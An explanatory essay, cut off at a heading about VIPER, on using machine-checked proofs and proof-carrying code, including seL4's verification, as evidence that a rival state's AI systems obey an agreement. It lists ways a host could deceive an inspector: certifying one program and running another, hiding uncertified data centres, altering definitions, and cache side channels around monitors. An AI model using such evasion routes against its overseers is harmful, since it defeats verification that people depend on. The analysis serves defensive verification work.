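# Machine-checked proofs as evidence between rival states

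## Why checking a proof takes less trust than producing one

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument written in enough detail that a computer program can test every step against fixed rules. Mathematicians use such proofs to settle theorems, and engineers use them to show that a program or chip does what its designers require. Governments might one day use them too. Suppose two governments agree to limit what their AI systems may do, and each expects the other to cheat. One gives the other a file containing a formal statement that a certain system never does some forbidden thing, along with a proof. What can the receiving government conclude from the file if it doesn't trust the system's developers, the AI that wrote the proof, or the government that sent it?

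A certificate is a file containing a proof that a program can check. The proof generator is the person, program or AI that produced the proof, and the proof checker is the program that tests it. The host is the state that owns the system, and the inspector is the state that examines it. The inspector can write the checker itself, and then it does not have to trust the generator. Proof-carrying code, a 1990s scheme for running programs from strangers, relies on this, as does Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal to accept proofs from untrusted AI systems.

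### From factors to formal proofs

The number 1,000,036,000,099 is the product of two whole numbers larger than one. Someone looking for them by trying the primes in order would fail 78,498 times, because no prime below a million divides it. The next prime, 1,000,003, does, and the other factor is 1,000,033. If a stranger supplies the pair, checking it takes a minute with a pencil. A million times 1,000,033 is 1,000,033,000,000, three times 1,000,033 is 3,000,099, and the two add up to the original number. It doesn't matter whether the stranger is a known liar or found the factors by luck, because a wrong pair would give a different product.

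The factoring example is a little too easy. A pair of factors proves that something exists, but most safety claims are that something doesn't exist, such as an input that makes the program leak the key or a sequence of commands that opens the valve. No single example can prove that, so the generator has to supply an argument that a machine can follow.

A formal proof is such an argument in the form of a list. Each line is either a starting statement or a consequence of earlier lines under one of a few fixed rules, and the last line is the theorem. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, give a tiny one, which becomes readable if three switches p, q and r stand in for their numbered variables. There are five requirements:

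1. p is on or q is on.
2. p is off or q is on.
3. p is on or q is off.
4. p is off or r is on.
5. q is off or r is off.

The theorem is that no setting of the switches meets all five conditions. The proof adds four lines, each with a list of the earlier lines it depends on.

| Line | Claim | Lines it cites | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | p is on | 1, 3 | Supposes p is off. Line 1 then forces q on, and line 3 fails. |
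| 7 | q is on | 6, 2 | Supposes q is off. Line 6 puts p on, and line 2 fails. |
| 8 | r is on | 6, 4 | Supposes r is off. Line 6 puts p on, and line 4 fails. |
| 9 | contradiction | 7, 8, 5 | Lines 7 and 8 put q and r on, and line 5 fails. |

Anyone could try all eight settings of three switches, but nobody could try every setting of three hundred. The checker would still treat each line of the larger proof the same way. It never searches, because the proof lists which lines to use and in what order, and its check doesn't depend on why the generator chose line 6. If line 8 did not follow from the lines it cites, those lines would not produce a contradiction and the checker would reject the file.

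### Why a supplied proof escapes undecidability

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. The same limit applies to most of what an inspector would like to know about software. No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will ever do something forbidden.

Barendregt and Wiedijk explain in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* that provability is undecidable, but that it is decidable whether a given text is a proof of a given statement. The generator has to find a proof about one particular program, using any method that works, and it may fail. The checker only has to go through the steps of the supplied proof, so it always finishes.

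This puts the burden of finding a proof on the host. Some safe programs have no proof that anyone can find, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem some true statements have no proof at all in the chosen logic. An inspector that accepts only certificates will therefore reject some harmless systems. For the inspector, that is better than accepting a dangerous one, but the host probably has to design its system with the proof in mind from the start, because a later search for a proof may well fail.

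### De Bruijn's criterion and Pollack's two questions

This only moves the worry from the proof to the checker, which is also a program and may have bugs. The standard answer comes from the Dutch mathematician N.G. de Bruijn, who conceived the proof language Automath in 1968. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, count it as the first theorem prover that actually worked. De Bruijn's idea was that the system should write out its proofs in full, in a form plain enough for a small separate program to check. A proof assistant (software for writing formal proofs) that does this meets the de Bruijn criterion, a term that the blogger pqnelson traces to a 1997 paper by Barendregt. It then doesn't matter how large or buggy the part that finds the proofs is. Someone who completely distrusts a proof can write their own checker, which Paulson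 (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, considers the criterion's main selling point.

Some proof assistants don't keep a full proof for others to check. Robin Milner's Edinburgh LCF, a design with many descendants, discarded each step of a proof after performing it, because the computers of the 1970s had too little memory to keep the steps. It stored only the theorems, and the programming language guaranteed that only the official rules could create one. This protects an honest user very well but gives a rival very little assurance, since, as Paulson concedes, the system produces no certificate for independent checking and a sceptic has to trust its kernel, the part that applies the rules. An inspector therefore needs the full proof, unless they rerun the entire development on their own copy of the software.

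In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Robert Pollack (1997) considers how a sceptic should respond to someone who hands over some computer files and claims that they prove Fermat's last theorem. He splits the problem into two questions. The first is whether the files contain a valid derivation in the stated logic. A machine can answer this, provided the reader has a simple checker that only tests explicit steps, and has read and understood its code. The second is which theorem the derivation proves. No machine can answer that, because the reader must compare the formal statement with the theorem they have in mind. But they can skip the thousands of intermediate lemmas and study only the final statement, the definitions it depends on and the assumptions.

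Machine checking helps only if the checker is shorter than the proofs. Pollack reports J Moore's remark that, for years, anyone who wanted to believe the results of the early prover NQTHM would have done better to read the proofs themselves, because the program was longer than all of them combined.

Two of Pollack's side remarks matter more between states than they did among mathematicians. He rejects using cryptography to certify that a tool has already checked a theorem, because he holds that the only way to accept a proof is to check it. A certificate from the host's computer is just another statement by the host. He also points out that the written record of a probabilistic test convinces nobody who did not toss the coins, since its author could have picked the outcomes.

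### How small a checker can be

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to establish its conclusion. For proof-carrying code, *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues) lists three things in the code that a user must explicitly trust: the logic, the formal definition of safety, and the checker. The appeal of this approach is that the user doesn't have to trust the program that found the proof.

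A proof checker can be very short. Metamath, a language for formal proofs, has one basic operation, substituting expressions for variables. Its largest collection contains over 40,000 proofs built on the axioms of set theory. Raph Levien's Python verifier for Metamath is 300 lines long by his count and 350 by another. Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof* puts the kernel of HOL Light, a proof assistant in the LCF tradition, at fewer than 500 lines. The checker for proofs like the one about the switches is even shorter, and Cruz-Filipe and colleagues print all 25 lines of its Python code.

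Short programs deserve a careful reading all the same. That 25-line checker takes the starting requirements from the same file as the proof. A dishonest generator could slip in a sixth requirement that was never part of the problem, derive a contradiction from it, and the program would print "VERIFIED". So the user must compare the starting lines with the real problem. A second version of the checker makes the comparison itself, and for that version Cruz-Filipe and colleagues proved the following theorem in the proof assistant Coq:

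for every problem *c* and every supplied file *O*, if refute(*c*, *O*) = true, then *c* has no solution.

Here "refute" is the checker. The theorem applies to "every supplied file", including those written by careless authors or enemies. A checker with this property is sound, and a soundness bug is an error that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. A verified checker comes with a machine-checked proof of its own soundness. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports first steps towards one for Lean, another widely used proof assistant.

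Verifying a checker reduces the trusted base but doesn't eliminate it. The base now includes Coq and the translation from Coq into a program that runs. For speed, the team also replaced Coq's numbers with OCaml's native integers, a change that the theorem does not cover and that the team describes as routine to check. Pollack also noticed a circularity, since the proof that a checker is sound is another long formal proof that somebody has to check with some tool.

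The other remedy is to have several checkers. Five verifiers, written by different people in five programming languages, routinely check Metamath's main collection of proofs, and all five are unlikely to have the same bug. The obvious course for a government is to write its own checker, which it can afford to do. Lean's logic is much richer than Metamath's, but the developer ammkrn, in *What is the kernel?*, thinks an amateur could write a checker even for Lean, though it is "not an afternoon project".

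### A proof of 200 terabytes

A proof that can be checked may still take a lot of computation to check. The best-known example concerns whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, is all one colour. The mathematician Ronald Graham had long offered a $100 prize for solving this problem. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

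One half of that result is much easier to check than the other. Anyone who has a good colouring up to 7,824 can test it in a second, as with a pair of factors. The other half rules out 2^7825 colourings, a number with 2,356 digits. The team turned the question into a large version of the switch puzzle, with one switch for each number and two requirements for each triple (at least one member is red, at least one is blue). They then split it into a million subproblems and ran 800 processor cores for about two days, using some 35,000 processor hours. The proof came to almost 200 terabytes. They write that, from a human point of view, proofs of this sort are "a giant heap of random information".

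Even after compression the proof filled 14 terabytes, too much to send around, so the team published a 68-gigabyte record of how they had split the problem. A sceptic can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in another 16,000. Together, that is nearly as much processor time as the original solution took. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later regenerated the proof and put it through their verified checker. The checking alone took 2,608 processor days (about 62,600 hours), well over the time taken by the original search.

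In this case, checking the proof no longer saves labour, but it still reduces what has to be trusted. Nobody has to trust the solver, which depended on hand-tuned constants that its own authors call magic. Readers still have to trust the checker and the translation of the problem into switches, which a 19-line program performed.

Some of the work of checking can also be done in advance, by adding detail to the proof so that the checker has less to work out. On 280 problems from solver competitions, a checker for the detailed format of Cruz-Filipe and colleagues finished in 14 minutes, while a leading checker for the usual format needed more than a day. Adding the detail took the team days of computing, but an inspector doesn't need to trust that step, so the inspector could insist on the detailed format and have the host do the extra computing.

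### The seven conditions

After the inspector's checker accepts the file, seven things must still be true for the certificate to be useful evidence about a rival. Pollack's essay covers the first five in some form, and the last two matter most when the system belongs to someone else.

1. *Logic.* The rules and axioms are consistent. Gottlob Frege's were not, as Bertrand Russell showed in 1902, and from a contradiction the ordinary rules derive any statement at all, including the statement that a system is safe.
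2. *Checker.* The program accepts only what the rules allow. The proof assistant Isabelle once had a soundness problem because its kernel ran several threads at the same time.
3. *Machine.* The computer runs the checker faithfully. Intel's Pentium processor turned out in 1994 to get certain divisions wrong, a fault that Barendregt and Wiedijk recall.
4. *Statement.* The formal statement means what the inspector thinks it means. ammkrn describes how a sender could alter a definition deep in the file, where no referee will look, or hide the change behind characters that look alike on the screen.
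5. *Assumptions.* What the proof takes for granted about the world is true. A proof that a controller never lets a tank overheat may assume that the thermometer works.
6. *Identity.* The certified object is the one in use. A host could prove its theorem about one version of a program and run another.
7. *Completeness.* No uncertified object is hidden elsewhere. A host could certify the systems in ten data centres and keep quiet about the eleventh.

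Without relying on its rival, an inspecting state can choose a logic that its own mathematicians accept, write the checker, and run it on its own computers, preferably from several manufacturers. Pollack does not find it credible that independent platforms would agree on a wrong answer, but he was considering accidental faults. A state that fears sabotage will want at least one machine whose manufacturer its rival cannot influence.

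The statement being proved is harder to check than the proof. The inspector can read it at home, and Metamath Zero, a successor to Metamath, is designed to make that easier by combining a simple verifier with specifications that people can read. But an inspector who reads "the system never sends an unauthorised command" must also know which messages count as commands in the host's system, and the host knows that best. Paulson imagines a contractor who cuts corners on a verified operating system and conceals it, perhaps by tampering with the way the software displays formulas. He says that building a proof assistant to guard against such a user "smacks of paranoia", but between hostile governments such a user is the normal case.

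Assumptions, identity and completeness depend on sensors, computers and buildings that the host controls, and a checker in the inspector's capital has no access to them. The seL4 operating-system kernel, Huawei's equipment in Britain and the inspection of nuclear warheads test these three conditions, as well as the statement.

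## Proof-carrying code: accepting a program from a stranger

Operating system designers faced the inspector's problem on a small scale in the 1990s. The kernel is the core of an operating system (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant) and controls the computer's memory and devices. Application developers sometimes want to add code to it because code runs faster there, but one stray memory access inside the kernel can crash the machine or expose another user's data. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the author of such code send a proof of its safety with it, and they called the package proof-carrying code.

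### The exchange

The receiver first publishes a safety policy. The policy includes a procedure, called a verification-condition generator, that turns any program into a logical formula called its verification condition. It also includes axioms and rules for proving these formulas, and a precondition, which states what the receiver guarantees whenever it starts a program. If a program's verification condition has a proof, the program never breaks the policy.

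The producer writes the program in machine code, computes its verification condition, proves it, and sends the code and the proof in one file. The receiver extracts the code, computes the verification condition again, and checks that the enclosed proof proves that condition. If it does, the receiver can run the code any number of times without monitoring it. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* explains why both sides compute the condition. The producer needs something to prove, and the receiver needs to know that the proof is about the code in the file.

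Necula and Lee proved a theorem that lets the receiver skip all further checks. They defined an imaginary processor that behaves like the real one, except that it gets stuck before any forbidden memory access, and proved that a program whose verification condition is provable never gets stuck on it. The real processor lacks this safeguard, but it will run such a program the same way because the program would never trigger the safeguard.

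A digital signature would be quicker to check than a proof, but Necula and Lee point out that it shows only where a program came from, and that anyone can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

### A length check, worked through

Their main test case was the packet filter, a small routine that looks at every packet arriving from the network and decides whether a given application wants it. The kernel calls the filter with the packet's starting address and its length in bytes. For reading, the precondition comes down to two promises:

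- The length is at least 64, the minimum for an Ethernet packet.
- For every offset *i* that is a multiple of 8, from 0 up to but not including the length, the eight-byte word at start + *i* is readable.

Suppose a filter needs to read the word at offset 64. The shortest packets end just before it, so the filter has to check the packet's length. The generator works backward from the last instruction to the first, computing what must be true just before each one runs.

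| Line | Instruction | What must be true just before it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Return | Nothing |
| 3 | Read the word at start + 64 | start + 64 is readable |
| 2 | If *d* = 0, jump to line 4 | If *d* ≠ 0, start + 64 is readable |
| 1 | Set *d* to length − 64 | If length − 64 ≠ 0, start + 64 is readable |

The verification condition is therefore that, for all starting addresses, lengths and memory contents that satisfy the precondition, if length − 64 ≠ 0, then start + 64 is readable. The proof is short. The precondition requires the length to be at least 64, so if length − 64 ≠ 0, the length is more than 64. Since 64 is a multiple of 8 and less than the length, the second promise applies to it, and the word at start + 64 is readable.

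Suppose someone tampers with the file on its way to the receiver. If they delete line 2, the condition becomes "start + 64 is readable", with no "if". The old proof doesn't prove that, and no other proof can, because the policy doesn't guarantee it for a 64-byte packet. If they change the proof, the checker finds a broken step or the wrong conclusion. If they change the offset in line 3 to 56, the program is still safe, but the receiver rejects it because the proof no longer matches. An attacker can therefore stop a safe program from running but can't get an unsafe one accepted.

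Some changes to a program still pass the check. Necula and Lee's policy for packet filters puts no condition on the filter's answer, so an attacker could make the filter reject every packet without changing the formula that the proof must establish. The kernel's memory would still be safe, but the application would receive nothing. A certificate covers only the properties in the policy, so a receiver who needs other guarantees has to add them to the policy.

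The policy itself may also be slightly wrong. Necula and Lee's prose description restricts reads to the packet and a small scratch area, but their formula allows a read of any word that begins inside the packet. With a 65-byte packet, the filter above therefore reads seven bytes past the end. That is harmless if the kernel leaves nothing sensitive there, but no proof checker would detect the mismatch between the description and the formula.

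A generator working backwards through a loop would never finish, so the producer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true on every pass. The receiver doesn't have to trust the invariant, because the verification condition requires the producer to prove that it is true on entry, that each pass preserves it, and that it is strong enough to justify the memory accesses. Necula and Lee tried this on a 39-instruction checksum routine, whose invariant they had to write by hand. The receiver checked the proof in 3.6 milliseconds, and the routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version.

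### Four packet filters

For the main experiment, Necula and Lee wrote four filters in hand-tuned assembly language for the DEC Alpha, a 1990s processor, and ran them on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University.

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Whole file, with proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
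| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the prover needed no help, which was thousands of times longer than checking it. The checker was about five pages of C.

The standard alternative, the BSD Packet Filter, interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran, and was about ten times slower. The TCP filter made up for the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets, or a little over a second at the traffic Necula and Lee observed. But much of this speed advantage came from hand-tuned assembly code. A comparison with software fault isolation, a rival method that inserts safety checks into the machine code, better measures the benefit of the proofs. Necula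 and Lee inserted such checks into their own filters and found that the versions with proofs ran about 25% faster than those with the checks.

The four programs were tiny and contained no loops. Necula and Lee call their theorem prover "admittedly a toy". When it could not complete a proof, the programmer had to add new facts about arithmetic, for instance that a number greater than zero is also at least zero. Each became an axiom, and a receiver has to be sure that every axiom is true.

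### Errors in the rules

Necula admits that he chose the arithmetic axioms "a bit haphazardly", adding more as he needed them. The rule that *x* + 8 is greater than *x* holds for ordinary integers but fails for 64-bit numbers at the top of their range, because they wrap round to zero after the largest. If a policy contained that rule, a producer could use it to prove false statements about addresses, and even a flawless checker would accept the proofs.

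The danger grew when researchers applied proof-carrying code to real programming languages. SpecialJ, a system for running Java programs, took rules about Java's data types as axioms. Necula's textbook chapter *Proof-Carrying Code* puts the number of rules for Java at about 150. Christopher League, Zhong Shao and Valery Trifonov found an error in SpecialJ's typing rules. Such an error is worse than a bug in one program, because every proof that exploits it is valid under the published rules. A second checker would accept those proofs too, since it would apply the same rules.

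The receiver also had to trust the verification-condition generator. If it overlooked a memory access, the formula would omit that access and the producer would not have to prove it safe. Appel and colleagues put SpecialJ's trusted base at 36,000 lines, compared with 50,000 to 200,000 for other systems that run Java. They also cite a finding that the first browsers able to run Java had about one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, SpecialJ's trusted base would have had about a dozen, though this is only a rough indication because the browsers were quite different programs.

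### Proofs from the processor upwards

Andrew Appel's remedy, foundational proof-carrying code, removes the typing rules and the generator from the policy, leaving only a description of the processor in ordinary logic. The state of the machine is the contents of its registers and memory, and each instruction is a relation between one state and the next. After an "add", for example, one register holds the sum of two others, and the remaining registers and memory are unchanged. An illegal instruction or a forbidden memory access has no next state. A program is safe if, wherever it is loaded in memory, every state it can reach has a next state.

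To the receiver, the program is then just a list of numbers, and the theorem is that this list is safe. A producer can still reason about Java's data types, but has to prove every typing rule from the description of the processor. A false rule can no longer be included as an axiom, because the producer would have to prove it as a lemma and would fail.

Appel and colleagues built such a system for the Sparc processor with a trusted base of 2,668 lines. Of these, 1,865 are axioms and definitions, including 1,005 that describe what the processor's instructions do and 460 that describe how numbers encode them. The remaining 803 lines are a C program. More than half of it reads in the definitions, and only 167 lines check the proof. A sceptic who reads all of this will spend most of the time working out what the theorem means, which was Pollack's second question.

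The checker's designers tried to keep the trusted base small. The checker uses no library functions, in case an adversary knows of a bug in one. The designers rewrote the definitions more explicitly so that nobody would have to trust 5,000 lines of software that filled in omitted details. They described only part of the Sparc's instruction set and made every other instruction illegal, which is inconvenient for the code's producer but safe for its receiver.

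The foundational approach requires the producer to produce longer and harder proofs. Necula concedes that his own design is "somewhat less trustworthy", but it requires less work from the producer and has worked on very large programs. Between rival states the foundational approach looks better, because the host does the extra work. The receiver must still check that those thousand lines about Sparc instructions describe the chip in the machine.

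### Linux asks for proofs

Linux faces the same problem on a much larger scale. Its eBPF system, a descendant of the 1990s packet filters, lets users load programs into the kernel, whose verifier must determine on its own whether each one is safe. The verifier grew from about 7,300 lines in 2019 to about 17,900 in 2023. Sun and Su call it complicated and error-prone in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, and report that frequent updates keep introducing soundness bugs.

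The verifier also rejects many safe programs, because it tracks values only roughly. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, a proposal to the Linux developers, gives an example. A program reduces an unpredictable number to 0 or −1, then takes its bitwise AND with −134, which leaves either 0 or −134. A later branch runs only if the value is −136, which is impossible, but the verifier's rough record doesn't rule it out. The verifier therefore follows the branch, finds that it reads an unset register, and rejects the program.

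Under Sun's patches, the kernel records the calculation exactly and sends a formula to user space, the part of the system where ordinary programs run. A solver there, called cvc5, proves in 715 steps that the value can never be −136. Once the kernel has checked the proof, the verifier drops the branch. Solvers of this kind have more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel doesn't have to trust that code because it checks the proof itself, using a checker of about 5,000 lines that applies 50 rules.

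Sun reports that 403 of 512 previously rejected programs now pass, and that even the largest proofs, at around 8 megabytes, take about three seconds to check. In a first reply, which he said was not yet a review, the Linux developer Alexei Starovoitov (2025) asked about the sample, noting that Sun's collection held about 1,500 program files and that many of the failures were similar. Sun (2025) answered that he had removed duplicates by comparing the verifier's logs. The 403 successes may still come from fairly few weaknesses in the verifier.

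The patches let Linux accept more programs, but they don't shrink its trusted base. The kernel still relies on the old verifier and adds the new checker to it, so any soundness bugs in the old verifier remain. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), a proposal for a conference talk in October 2026, comes closer to the 1996 design. An untrusted program in user space would find the whole safety argument, including the loop invariants, and the kernel would only check it. Fink's prototype handles a subset of eBPF programs, and he calls his results preliminary.

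For Fink, a central problem is the safety policy the proof generator and the checker have to share. It must cover every instruction and every kernel function a program may call, and keep up as these change. His talk would also address how the code the kernel checks relates to the code the processor runs. Necula and Lee checked the machine instructions themselves. Linux checks an intermediate code and usually translates it into machine instructions afterwards, so the translator is also part of the trusted base.

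### Proofs about single answers

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the idea to an AI system's answers instead of its code, under the name proof-carrying output. A named authority publishes a precise rule about inputs and outputs, such as how to calculate a tax. The AI returns its answer with a proof that the answer follows the rule, and the user checks the proof with independent software. Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment in a ledger that allows additions but no changes. The commitment covers the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the time and the version of the checker. The user reveals the proof only if an auditor asks for it.

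Avni and colleagues have working examples for tax calculation, self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations. They regard the ledger as their main contribution to security, because it prevents users from later denying what they relied on. Their work does not cover free-form prose, whether the inputs are authentic, or whether the rule is correct.

This would suit an AI system that stays under someone else's control, because only the answer has to be shared. But a proof that one tax bill is right is not evidence about the system's next answer, or about answers that are never entered in the ledger. A government worried about what a rival's AI might do in secret would learn very little from the answers the rival chose to certify.

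### Policy, code and processor in the same hands

In Necula and Lee's exchange, the receiver writes the policy, holds the code and runs it. Holding the code matters most, because it lets the receiver compute the verification condition from the same bytes it will execute, which satisfies the identity condition. Completeness is nearly as easy to satisfy, since an extension can't properly enter the kernel without going through the check.

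An inspecting state would have none of these advantages if the system stayed in its rival's data centre. The two governments would have to agree on the policy. Necula and Lee suggested a version in which the producer proposes a policy, but the receiver would accept it only after establishing that it implied some basic notion of safety. The host would be very unlikely to hand over the code of its most valuable AI system, so the inspector would have to trust the host to supply the right verification condition, and a valid proof might then be about a different program. Even if the inspector saw the right code, the host could load a different program the next day.

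## seL4: what a full correctness proof leaves to be trusted

The longest filter in Necula and Lee's experiment had 47 instructions, and its proof covered only memory safety. The operating-system kernel seL4 has more than 9,000 lines of code, and its main proof covers everything most of this code does. A team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished that proof on 29 July 2009. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, that day the team removed the last "sorry", the word that stands in for a missing proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

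seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to the few jobs that need full control of the processor. It divides memory between programs, switches between them, passes their messages and checks what each may access. Device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. The aim is to contain damage. If an attacker takes over a drone's camera software, the kernel should keep them away from the flight controls.

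### From specification to machine code

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail. The levels differ, for example, in how they describe the scheduler, which decides what runs next.

| Level | Size | The scheduler at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | Pick any program that is ready to run, or leave the processor idle |
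| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle | Search the queues from the highest priority to the lowest, and run the first program that is ready |
| C code | 8,700 lines | The same search, written with pointers and arrays |

The proofs connect neighbouring levels by refinement, which means that the lower level never does anything the upper level forbids. The team defined a relation *R* that matches states of the detailed machine with states of the abstract one. They then proved, for every kind of step the detailed machine can take:

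if *R*(σ, *s*) and *s* → *s*′, then there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and *R*(σ′, *s*′).

Here *s* is a detailed state and σ is an abstract one. If the two machines start in matching states, they match after one step, and so after any number of steps. The steps include those of user programs, which the model allows to change anything they can access in any way, so the theorem holds even when the programs are malicious. If the proof's assumptions are true, the kernel therefore never crashes, gets stuck in a loop or follows a bad pointer.

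An inspector could therefore read the abstract specification instead of the C code. Klein and colleagues put the specification at a third of the code's length when both are written in the same notation. But a scheduler that left the processor idle for ever would satisfy the abstract description in the table. Only the executable specification, which is longer, rules that out, so an inspector who cares whether a monitoring program ever gets to run has to read it too.

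The 2009 proof stopped at the C code, so anyone relying on it had to trust the compiler that turned the C into machine code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how translation validation removed the compiler from the trusted base. A tool checks that the one file of machine code the compiler produced behaves as the C code requires, without anyone having to prove the compiler itself correct. The tool takes the meaning of each instruction from a formal model of the Arm processor developed at Cambridge. The check protects against a compromised compiler as well as a buggy one, as noted on the blog microkerneldude.

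This last link is a little weaker than the others because automatic solvers do part of the checking outside Isabelle. The 2014 paper acknowledges that the result is therefore not, strictly speaking, a single end-to-end theorem in Isabelle.

### Integrity and confidentiality

A specification describes what the kernel does, but most users want to know whether it keeps their programs apart, which later theorems address directly. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* defines integrity to mean that an application cannot modify data without authorisation, and confidentiality to mean that it cannot learn information from other applications without authorisation. The confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference, which roughly means that if application A has no permitted way to send information to application B, then B sees the same thing whatever A does.

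Both theorems depend on how the system is configured. If an administrator gives two programs write access to each other's memory, the kernel will correctly let them overwrite each other. The first confidentiality theorem had stricter conditions. NICTA (2013) listed three: no device may access memory directly, the kernel may not pass device interrupts to programs, and nobody may change the communication channels between partitions while the system runs. A host could truthfully present this theorem and then run the kernel in a configuration the theorem does not cover.

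### Twenty person-years

Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including 9 spent on tools and libraries. It is 200,000 lines long, which Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates would fill about 3,500 printed pages. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second, similar kernel to take only 6 person-years.

Before the proof about the C code began in earnest, people using and porting the kernel had found 16 defects in it. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or code that a programmer had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

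Changes to a proved system can also require a lot of work. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. The proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines by 2014, and *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick 2022) put the proofs at more than a million lines. A government that accepted a certificate for a system under active development would need a new one after every update.

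The proofs also differ by processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with two later announcements, Heiser's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021) and the Foundation's *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* (2026).

| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 32-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
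| RISC-V, 64-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, announced 2021 |
| Arm, 64-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | Not listed |
| x86, 64-bit | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Each row applies only to particular boards and settings. The version of seL4 that uses several processor cores at once has no such proof on any board. Large computers in data centres have many cores and often x86 processors, so the least has been proved about seL4 on the machines an AI agreement would most likely cover.

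### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* advises anyone worried about the proofs to worry about the assumptions, not about Isabelle. Events have justified that worry for nearly every assumption it lists.

The proofs assume that the processor behaves as the formal model describes. Modern processors predict which instructions will come next and run them early. They discard the results of wrong predictions, but traces remain in the cache, a small fast memory, and a program can sometimes recover secrets from those traces by timing its own reads. The Meltdown and Spectre attacks, made public in January 2018, used this to read memory that the processor was supposed to protect. That April, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release* (2018) added defences for x86 processors. The attacks showed how far a real chip can depart from its formal model, though they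 did not refute any theorem, because the x86 version has no confidentiality proof.

Even where seL4 has a confidentiality proof, it covers only the channels in the proof's model. If two programs that the kernel keeps apart share a cache, one can send a signal by filling the cache or leaving it alone, and the other can read the signal by timing its own memory accesses. The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that its model leaves such channels out. In 2026, researchers at UNSW Sydney were still trying to prove that seL4 can close them, a property they call time protection. The gap would matter if an inspector's monitoring software ran on the same machine as the host's secret AI model, since the host would want proof that the monitor could not read the AI model through the cache.

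A few hundred lines of assembly code deal with the hardware directly, and the proofs assume that they are correct. The proofs also assume that the kernel's instructions for managing the cache have no effect on its behaviour, which is true only if the kernel uses them properly. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) fixed a misuse of these instructions on 32-bit Arm, the architecture with the fullest set of proofs. The kernel could try to clean a region of memory that was no longer mapped, and crash.

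The theorems apply only once the kernel is in memory and in a correct starting state. About 1,200 lines of boot code put it there, and nobody has proved the current version correct. The foundation reports finding small defects in this code too.

Many devices, including network cards, write to memory without going through the processor. Such a device could overwrite the kernel, so the proofs assume that it is absent or well behaved. A useful computer usually needs a network card, so someone must also verify the card's driver. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) include a talk from the American company Galois on verifying an Ethernet driver for a deployed system, using a model of the device reconstructed from Intel's datasheet. Datasheets are often incorrect or incomplete, according to another talk at the same meeting.

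A rival government would probably single out one item on the list, the kernel's own use of virtual memory, the hardware mechanism that separates programs. That use rests on conditions that the team worked out by hand. The foundation writes, "You have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

The verified code has a very good record. The seL4 Foundation says that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in it, while every class of unverified code has had some. This is the project's account of its own product, but the code is public and many people would like to prove the claim wrong.

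### Attacks on a helicopter

The American defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 against live attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt its mission computer on seL4 and put older software, such as the camera system, into separate compartments.

In a 2015 exercise, DARPA gave the red team of professional hackers control of one compartment from the start and six weeks to get from there to the rest of the aircraft. They failed. In a test flight in February 2017, attacks from rogue camera software and an infected USB stick compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew on safely. DARPA later invited anyone to "steal this drone" at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2021. According to Heiser (2022), a leader of the seL4 project, every attack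 failed.

The exercise was a demanding test of isolation because the attackers started inside the system. It also showed that engineers can retrofit a verified kernel to an existing vehicle without rewriting all its software, which matters for cost. But the red team attacked only through software and did not test what an owner could do by replacing the kernel.

### VIPER: a quarrel over the word "proved"

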